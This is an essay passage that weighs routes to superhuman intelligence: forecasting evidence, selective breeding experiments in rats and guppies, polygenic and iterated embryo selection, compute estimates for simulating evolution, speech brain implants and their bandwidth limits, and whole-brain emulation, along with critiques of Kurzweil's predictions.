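People who expected fast progress have done well on questions about benchmarks, which is a reason to take their later dates more seriously. How much more seriously depends on what the other views predicted. Suppose someone starts with three possibilities:

- Progress leads to superintelligence by 2030 (10% likely at the start).
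- AI advances fast wherever a computer can check the answers, but slowly elsewhere (30%).
- AI advances slowly everywhere (60%).

Suppose also that the Olympiad gold medal had a 60% chance under each of the first two possibilities, and only 5% under the third. After the medal, the first possibility rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.27 = 22% and the second to 67%, while the third falls to 11%. The result more than doubles the chance of superintelligence by 2030, but most of the probability goes to uneven progress, under which the medal was equally likely. The starting numbers are invented, but the same holds for any test that AI was expected to pass under both of the first two possibilities.

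More informative evidence would come from questions where the two views imply different answers, such as whether AI will soon match the best people at choosing research directions or running an organisation. Few such questions have known outcomes.

The 2022 tournament also provides little evidence about whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

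## Selection for intelligence: breeding, embryos and simulated evolution

Most forecasters expect engineers to design a superintelligence. Another proposal is to produce one by selection, the process that produced human intelligence. This approach, called forced evolution, means deliberately directing or speeding up selection in organisms or software to raise intelligence.

### Breeding rats and guppies

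Selective breeding works, and geneticists can predict how fast. The standard formula is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

- S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole population.
- h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up.
- R is the response, the gap between the offspring's average and the old population average.

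Suppose a trait averages 100 and has a heritability of 0.4. If a breeder mates animals that average 110, their offspring should average 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 104. The equation predicts one generation at a time, because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation it depends on. It also predicts the change in the trait the breeder measured, which may differ from the trait the breeder wanted to improve.

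In the classic experiment on breeding for learning ability, the psychologist Robert Tryon counted how often rats entered blind alleys in a maze with 17 choice points. He then mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and did the same with those that made the most. Within seven generations he had two distinct strains, "maze-bright" and "maze-dull". To rule out upbringing as the cause, he had mothers of each strain raise pups of the other.

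The measurements were as reliable as those of a good IQ test. Tryon (1942), in *Individual Differences*, reports a reliability of 0.99 for errors in the 17-choice maze. When rats relearned the maze six to eight months later, their new scores correlated about 0.8 with the old ones. Tryon still advised against calling the result "maze ability", because he had measured errors in one maze under one set of conditions.

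Later experiments supported him. Markowitz and Sorrells (1969), in *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, tested 25 descendants of the two strains. The rats had to choose between a lit and a dark compartment to avoid an electric shock, and the correct choice switched each time they had learned it. The "dull" rats needed 93 trials on average and the "bright" ones 119. When the task was to turn left or right, the strains did equally well. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that about equal numbers of bright and dull rats chose a shortcut in a later experiment. It suggests that rats could have solved Tryon's maze by memorising a sequence of turns or by following the scent of earlier rats. Much of the advantage that Tryon's bright rats had in his maze did not carry over to other tasks.

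Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues selected guppies for brain size instead of test performance, in an experiment described in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*. They let three groups of 75 pairs breed, then dissected the parents to weigh their brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length.

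After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% heavier than in the small-brained lines. Scientific American reports that large-brained females did much better on a simple number task, while males showed no benefit. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and 19% fewer offspring.

Healy and Rowe questioned whether larger brains had improved learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the claim in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) later supported it with an experiment in which large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. By the fifth generation, the difference in brain size had reached 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons. But *Brain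 size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, which tested 96 females from the seventh generation, found no link between brain size and the strategy a fish used when the correct choice kept switching. Selection can therefore improve performance on some mental tasks within a few generations, with physical drawbacks, but neither experiment produced animals that were better at everything.

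### Predicting test scores from DNA

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose among embryos. An embryo can't take an intelligence test, so selecting for intelligence depends on predicting it from DNA.

Heritability is a poor guide to how well selection for intelligence works. Twin studies usually put the heritability of adult IQ at 50% or more, but that figure describes differences within one population in one environment. It doesn't identify the genes involved or rule out large environmental effects, such as the rise in scores across generations.

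To find relevant genes, researchers run genome-wide association studies. They compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at millions of positions and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. A polygenic score adds up the results:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), and β is the variant's estimated effect. Each effect is tiny, so a useful score needs thousands of variants.

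A genetic variant can predict test scores without affecting its carrier's brain. Parents who carry it may provide a different home, or it may be more common in richer regions. Siblings share their parents and home, so comparing them removes most of these influences and leaves the direct genetic effects. Only direct effects matter for choosing among embryos, because all of a couple's embryos have the same parents.

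DNA predicts differences in mental traits much less well between siblings than between unrelated people. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* combined studies of unrelated people and concluded that common variants could explain more than 33% of the variance in intelligence scores. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large sibling study that puts the limit at 14%. The genetic score for IQ available when he wrote explained only 4.9%.

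The effects that remain are also poorly understood. Gusev discusses an analysis of British data in which variants' direct effects on cognitive ability correlated at −0.59 with their associations through the family. This would mean variants that raise a child's own ability tend to go with family circumstances that lower it. He suspects the correlation comes from a hidden flaw in the data rather than a real opposition between parents' and children's genes.

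According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, scores also lose accuracy in people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, most of whom have been of European descent.

### Choosing one embryo out of ten

The expected gain from picking the highest-scoring embryo is

gain = E × 15 × √(v ÷ 2)

- v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score captures through direct effects.
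- The 2 is there because siblings have half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population.
- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- E is how far the best of several random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54.

If a score captures 5% of the variance, the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.025 = 2.37 points, and the best of ten is expected to be 1.54 × 2.37 = 3.6 points above average. More embryos help less and less:

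| Embryos | Gain if the score captures 5% | Gain if the score captures 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

Gusev considers ten healthy embryos already optimistic, and some of those chosen will not lead to a birth.

These are averages, and individual children vary far more. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, two siblings typically differ by much more than 3.6 points, so the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 60% of the time.

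Karavani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). With the polygenic scores available then, they expected selecting embryos to add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. They also tested the method on large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

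Companies now advertise larger gains. According to a reader's comment in the online magazine Aporia, a tool on the website of the screening company Herasight shows a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula above, the score would have to explain about 18% of the variance through direct effects, nearly four times the 4.9% that Gusev reports and more than his limit of 14%. The claim could still be true, because short, unreliable tests lower such estimates, and a company with better test data could find a higher limit. But because it exceeds a published limit, it needs independent replication on siblings.

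The decisive evidence would be the test results of children whose parents selected them as embryos by polygenic screening. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most data on this screening come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, reports that fertility clinics don't offer it as standard care and that professional societies say it isn't ready. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) observes that companies already sell it to parents who want "intelligent" children, and recommends that policymakers consider a ban, with possible later exceptions for serious diseases.

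### Repeated selection in the laboratory

A gain of three or four points, or even seven, leaves a child well within the normal human range. The proposal that could go beyond it is iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in its current form in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
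2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes have added up.

A human generation normally takes 20 years or more, but a round of this process might take months. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos once would gain 11.5 IQ points, five rounds less than 65 and ten rounds less than 130. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they expected ordinary one-round selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

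The estimate of 11.5 points assumes that embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that captures 50% of the variance. If the score captured only 5%, ten rounds of selection would add at most about 36 points, even if every round gained as much as the first. An increase of 130 points from the average of 100 would also mean an IQ of 230, far above any score that psychologists can calibrate.

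Several steps are untested:

- Nobody has made a baby from eggs or sperm grown from human stem cells, although researchers have done it in mice. EA Forum reports that the median forecaster on Metaculus expects the first such birth by 2033.
- Cells pick up mutations and other damage as they grow in the laboratory, and every round gives them more time to do so.
- Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but sit near ones that do. Each round reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs, so the score becomes less accurate.
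- The score assumes that effects simply add up. Researchers estimated them in people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and no one has ever had the combinations that ten rounds would produce.
- Some of the chosen variants may harm health or other abilities, as selection for brain size reduced guppies' guts and fertility.

Farm animals provide the best evidence that effects can keep adding up. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms. Selection had moved body weight far outside its original range. But chicken breeders weighed grown birds in every generation and could reject unhealthy ones, whereas iterated embryo selection would go through many generations without any child growing up. Fast-growing chickens also suffer from leg and heart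 problems.

The philosopher David Pearce (2012) extrapolates further in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He predicts that people will edit their own genes and use the intelligence they gain to make better edits, until they reach superintelligence. He expects changes to embryos alone to take hundreds or thousands of years, so his forecast depends on adults altering their own brains. He accepts that proper trials would take decades and would probably not get ethical approval, but he expects enthusiasts to experiment without them. He offers no measured gain in human intelligence from any such edit, so nobody can estimate whether one round of editing would make the next one easier.

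Time is an obstacle for every biological route. If the first child from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm were born in 2033, that child would reach adulthood in the 2050s, and a child produced by ten rounds of selection would do so even later.

### If evolution could do it, can engineers?

An evolutionary algorithm makes many variants of a program, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. Each generation can take seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses language models to propose the variations, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Searches like this succeed when a computer can score each variant quickly and correctly, and nobody has such a score for general intelligence.

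Some writers draw a much broader conclusion from natural evolution, that people can build machines with human-level intelligence. Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. David Chalmers argued from two premises: evolution produced human intelligence without any miracle, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

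In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, evolution produced intelligence without foresight, which suggests that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by some method of their own. In the other, engineers will copy evolution's method on fast computers. Both versions assume that human intelligence was reasonably likely to evolve.

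We can't confirm that assumption just by observing that intelligence evolved on Earth. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of those planets. Because of this observation selection effect, we may be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how lucky our ancestors were.

The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more such observers, so the assumption favours that theory by a factor of around 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data may seem objectionable.

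The self-sampling assumption instead treats you as a random member of all observers who exist. Under this rule, we learn nothing from traits that intelligence requires, because every observer's ancestors had them. We can still learn from traits that evolved outside our own ancestry, so Shulman and Bostrom look for abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved good memory and tool use. So did crows and elephants, which separated from our line about 300 million and 100 million years ago. It therefore doesn't seem to take extraordinary luck for a fairly clever animal to evolve from one with a simple nervous system.

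Timing also limits how many hard steps the evolution of intelligence could have required. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Intelligence appeared on Earth after roughly four-fifths of the planet's habitable period. If it requires n hard steps in sequence, and all of them happen within the habitable period, the chance that they finish in the first four-fifths is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for 7 steps but only about 2 in 10 billion for 100. Evolution therefore can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps, and probably at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

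This evidence doesn't rule out a single hard step that was almost infinitely unlikely, because the timing would look the same. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the evolution of the worm-like ancestor may already have taken a lot of luck, and no other species has evolved human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reasonably conclude that the objection weakens the argument without defeating it. But even a perfect version of the argument would support only human-level AI, because evolution has produced nothing that far exceeds the best humans.

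### How much computing would evolution take?

Copying evolution's method would require simulating an enormous number of brains. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in all animals at any one time, about a tenth of them in insects. Simulating one neuron very simply takes about 1,000 operations a second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would need to perform

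10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on the neuron model. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶, and another century of growth at the usual rate would only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could leave out much of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and could select for intelligence directly. The researchers say this might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which.

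Cotra made a simpler estimate in her 2020 report. She multiplied the time since the first neurons (10¹⁶ seconds) by the average number of animals alive (10²¹) and the operations per second in an average animal's brain (10⁴, about the rate for a tiny worm), which gives 10⁴¹ operations. She used this as a soft upper limit on the computing needed to train an AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, and gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast.

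Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review the criticisms of that estimate and propose their own upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰. They assume that all the energy Earth received from the Sun over a billion years produced computation as efficiently as a human body does. This assumption is very generous, since most sunlight never powers a brain. They admit that the conversion is strange and may be fundamentally flawed.

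The most serious criticism is that Cotra counted only brains. Animals evolved in a world that nature provided for free, but engineers would have to simulate it. The cost depends almost entirely on how much detail is necessary:

| What the simulation includes | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One Minecraft world for a billion years | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One present-day model of the atmosphere for a billion years | 4 × 10²⁹ |
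| All animal brains, with no environment (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Brains, plus 10¹¹ operations a second of surroundings for each animal | 10⁴⁸ |
| Every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

All rows except the fourth come from Ahuja and Schmidt's review, and the fourth is calculated by simple multiplication. Simulating a single shared world as crude as a video game would add almost nothing to Cotra's figure, but simulating a detailed one could add so much that the figure would no longer work as an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up.

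Training runs are far below all of these estimates for brains. The leading runs of 2026 used roughly 10²⁶ operations, and 10⁴¹ is a million billion times as much. If training runs grew fourfold a year, they would close that gap in about 25 years, but the energy required makes such growth very unlikely. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world now uses in about 100 million years. Even if chips became 200 times more efficient, roughly the limit that researchers have estimated for today's type of transistor, the operations would still use as much energy as the world now uses in more than 500,000 years.

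Engineers therefore can't simply rerun evolution, and so far they haven't needed to. By Cotra's estimate, 10²⁶ operations is about ten seconds of animal evolution, yet models trained with roughly that much can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One reason is that the models learn from text written by people, so they start with what evolved brains have already discovered. Their success supports the version of the argument in which engineers find their own method, and it makes 10⁴¹ operations a poor guide to when engineers will succeed.

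## Merging brains with machines: implants and brain emulation

Breeding and embryo selection aim to produce better brains. Supporters of merging humans with machines want to connect existing brains to computers, or copy brains into computers, so that human and machine intelligence become one system.

In his 2024 book, reviewed in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, Ray Kurzweil predicts that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045." He expects people to extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, into the cloud. In a 2005 book quoted in The New York Review of Books, he predicted that tiny robots in the brain would interact with neurons, and that the machine part of our intelligence would eventually outgrow the biological part. He bases his argument on the law of accelerating returns. "Millions-fold" has no unit, so nobody could check in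 2045 whether the prediction had come true.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, says that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. He says Neuralink's long-term purpose is a fast connection that lets us be "symbiotic with AI" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). His argument assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak.

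### How an implant turns brain activity into words

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and translates it into commands or text. The most accurate ones for speech use electrodes inside the brain. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. Surgeons insert four small grids of 64 electrodes each into the part of the brain that controls the muscles used in speech. Each electrode picks up the electrical activity of a few nearby neurons at most.
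2. A computer counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, which indicates that a neuron has fired, and measures the power of the signal. With 256 electrodes, this gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each of the 39 sounds of American English.
4. A language model finds the most likely words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, that fit the sounds.

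The network learns from sentences that the patient reads from a screen and tries to say. Brain signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining itself during use.

The system decodes attempts to speak, not thoughts in general. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) also reports recordings from part of Broca's area, which textbooks associate with producing language. These recordings contained little or no information about the words the patient was trying to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examines the words people say silently to themselves, because of concern that speech implants could reveal this private speech.

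### What patients have achieved

Willett and colleagues worked with one woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, worked with one man with ALS, and the 2026 paper follows the same man for longer. The results below therefore come from two people:

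| | Task | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Prompted sentences | 62 | 76% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted sentences | 32 | 97.5% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted sentences, spoken with voice | 31 | Over 99% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted sentences, mouthed silently | 50 | 96.5% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | The man's own sentences at home | 56 | 53% of sentences fully correct at first |

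The gain in accuracy between 2023 and 2024 made the technology practical. If errors are independent, a system that gets 76% of words right has a 7% chance of getting a ten-word sentence entirely right, while one that gets 97.5% of words right has a 78% chance.

The 2026 paper reports 99% accuracy and 56 words per minute, but under different conditions. The man reached 99% accuracy at about half that speed, while reading prompted sentences using his voice. At home he mostly mouthed words silently because it was less tiring. He corrected 13% of his sentences and rated another 26% as mostly correct.

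The implant still helps him greatly. Without it, he could communicate at 6 or 7 words per minute, using a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter. With it, he communicated more than 183,000 sentences in over 3,800 hours of home use and kept a full-time job. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes in each grid could still detect neurons firing. But wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers, and trained carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system.

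He also controls a computer cursor by imagining hand movements. On a grid of 196 squares he reached 2.9 bits per second, or roughly one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, reached 0.8 bits per second on the same grid. But with larger squares the eye tracker was faster than the implant, at 2.6 bits per second against 1.7.

### Trials that restore lost abilities

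Few people have had such implants. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a March 2025 review, found 15 studies of electrodes inside the brain, covering 29 cases. All were people with ALS, a brainstem stroke or a spinal cord injury.

Companies have since increased the numbers. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received his implant in January 2024 and uses it to move a cursor. Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" in *The Merge*. Some of the implant's electrode threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain in the weeks after surgery, and Neuralink changed its software to make up for the lost signals.

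In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The agency has not approved the implant itself. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far, and the company has not said how many will join the new trial (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Two rivals are at an earlier stage. Synchron had implanted its device, which sits in a blood vessel, in ten people by 2025, and Paradromics got permission in November 2025 for a speech trial starting with two people.

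These trials test whether people with paralysis can regain communication and control, not whether an implant makes anyone more intelligent. Card and colleagues did report a short test of mental function in 2024, but their patient got the highest possible score throughout, so the test could not have detected an improvement.

To test Musk's idea, researchers would have to give healthy volunteers the same AI system, some through an implant and others through a keyboard, and compare how many problems they solve. Comparing implant users with people working alone would not show that the implant itself helps, because people also solve more problems when they use the AI through a keyboard. Nobody has run such a trial, and it would be hard to justify brain surgery on healthy people for it.

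### Ten bits per second

Musk's assumption about the speed of thought is easier to test. Zheng and Meister estimate how much information people use or produce in different tasks, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist writes 120 words, or about 600 characters, per minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces

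120 ÷ 60 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

This is equivalent to choosing one of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) possible actions every second, as Meister explained to The Transmitter. The same formula puts speech implants on the same scale:

| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Implant in everyday use (2026) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant with prompted sentences (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
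| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |

The figures for implants are slightly too high because they count wrong words as information. Even so, the best speech implants run at about half the speed of a fast typist, and they could become two or three times faster before reaching the speed of conversation.

Zheng and Meister argue that the limit isn't the speed of our fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second while hardly moving. Memory champions learn the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second and strings of binary digits at about 5. The eye collects more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would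 communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits per second through an implant, a rate he could match with a telephone.

The number depends on the task and the method. Their table includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But a few tens of bits per second is still very slow for a computer connection, so Musk's argument still fails.

### Why a faster connection need not mean faster thought

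A faster connection between brain and computer speeds up only part of the work, just as AI that writes code speeds up only part of research. A writer who spends 45 minutes of every hour deciding what to say and 15 minutes typing it would be only a third faster if an implant made the typing instant.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes three things that people call bandwidth: how many signals an implant can record, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much the person wants to express. More electrodes clearly improve decoding. In an analysis by Willett and colleagues, doubling the number of electrodes multiplied the word error rate by 0.57, which would reduce 24% to about 14%. But a brain also prepares words that the person decides not to say. Someone has to choose among them, and a faster implant may only add more candidates.

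Critics of the 10-bit estimate object that it leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk and catch ourselves when we trip. But he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for working with AI.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle makes a different objection on behalf of Paradromics, which promotes high-capacity implants. A speed camera needs a detailed image to read a number plate, although the number is only a few characters long. An implant may likewise have to record a great deal of brain activity to extract a few bits of intention. Angle also points out that people want to see and move, not just make decisions, and that a spoken description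 of a landscape is no substitute for seeing it. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that such implants would speed up reasoning.

The most important uncertainty, which Jiang acknowledges, is whether the brain has a faster stream of ideas that no existing task reveals. The measurements can't rule this out because they all come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. The speedcubing result makes it less likely, but only an experiment with a much better implant could settle the question. Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who thinks that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the limit.

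A person and an AI system can achieve a lot together over a slow connection, because a short instruction, such as a request to prove a theorem, can start a long piece of work. The person can give that instruction by voice, without an implant, and the AI supplies nearly all the speed. If AI systems come to think thousands of times faster than people, a person who had to approve each step would slow them down even with an implant.

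### Maps and simulations of brains

The other route to merger is whole-brain emulation, copying a brain's structure into a computer and running it as a program. Kurzweil argues that the copy does not need to include every molecule. He compares a mind to a digital picture, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a USB drive. But he concedes that finding out how much detail the copy needs will be a major research project for the next two decades.

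To map a brain, researchers cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation in which each neuron fires when its inputs add up to a threshold. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and help start feeding.

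In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before slicing it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the wiring with what the neurons did. The data take up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has roughly 1.2 million times the volume of that sample, so the same method would produce about two billion terabytes.

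Brain simulations can be much larger than brain maps. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. They based it on general data about types of cells and how regions connect, because nobody has mapped every connection in a mouse's cortex. The simulation therefore doesn't copy any particular mouse, and its size is not evidence that it behaves like a mouse.

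### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but only roughly how strong each connection is. It doesn't show how connections change with learning, which chemicals are altering the neurons' behaviour at a given moment, or what the brain was doing when it died. Electron microscope maps also miss many direct electrical links between neurons.

These gaps matter in practice. In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Decades later, they still couldn't predict the worm's full range of behaviour from the diagram. The fly simulation did better on feeding, which relies on a fairly direct path from taste to movement, but this doesn't show that the same method would work for memory or planning.

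A good test would be whether an emulation predicts things its builders didn't use to make it, such as how the animal responds to a new situation. The emulation would also have to reproduce the individual animal. Researchers could train two mice to fear different sounds, map both brains, and check whether each emulation shows a fear response to the sound its mouse was trained to fear. Because mapping destroys the brain, they would have to record each mouse's behaviour first.

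A human emulation would need to match the original person's memories, skills and test scores about as closely as the person would match themselves on another day. Human intelligence tests would suit it better than other AI systems, because its abilities should correlate as they do in people. Even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original. It might run faster, or in many copies, but exceeding the best humans at nearly everything would take improvements that copying a brain doesn't provide.

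### The missing steps

Several things would have to happen between today's results and a merger:

- Implants would have to read plans and reasoning, not just attempts to move or speak. Nobody knows whether a half-formed idea exists in the brain in a form that a computer could decode.
- They would also have to put knowledge into the brain. Electrical stimulation can produce simple sensations, and in 2025 a retinal implant helped people with damaged central vision to read again. Skills are much harder. Jiang points out that copying one pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't work, because the pattern fits the first pianist's hands, muscles and experience.
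- Surgery would have to become safe enough for healthy people to choose it, and the implants would have to last for decades.
- Someone would have to show that an implant gives a person more ability than the same AI does through a screen or a microphone.
- For emulation, researchers would have to find out which details of a brain matter, record them in a whole human brain, and show that the copy works.

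No known law of physics forbids any of these. But nobody has measured the rate of progress on most of them, so we have no trend for calculating a date such as 2045.

### Kurzweil's critics and defenders

Some critics say that Kurzweil's confidence comes from a belief in purpose rather than from evidence. The New York Review of Books objects that he gives evolution a goal, although Darwin's theory has no place for one. He then treats movement towards that goal as progress, which is a value judgement, and concludes that the purpose of human life is to promote it. He says the universe's purpose is "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge". Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, similarly calls his law of accelerating returns a "secular teleology", meaning a belief that history is moving towards a fixed goal. She adds that his plan to link brains to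 the cloud requires neuroscience breakthroughs that are still speculative.

Kurzweil's defenders reply that the technologies he relied on have advanced much as he expected. The New Republic, which has doubts about his politics, says many of his long-range claims about computing power have been very accurate. His other predictions have a more mixed record, but AI has improved enormously since 2005, and people with paralysis now write emails through implants.

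The critics are right that a purpose of the universe is not a scientific finding and can't make a merger inevitable. This doesn't show that a merger is impossible, and The New York Review of Books says it is agnostic about the technology. The defenders' evidence is about computers, but a merger also depends on how fast people learn to read and change brains. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take about 26 doublings, or more than 180 years. A merger might need far fewer neurons, and newer methods can record many more in mice, but reaching Kurzweil's goal by 2045 would require a much faster trend.
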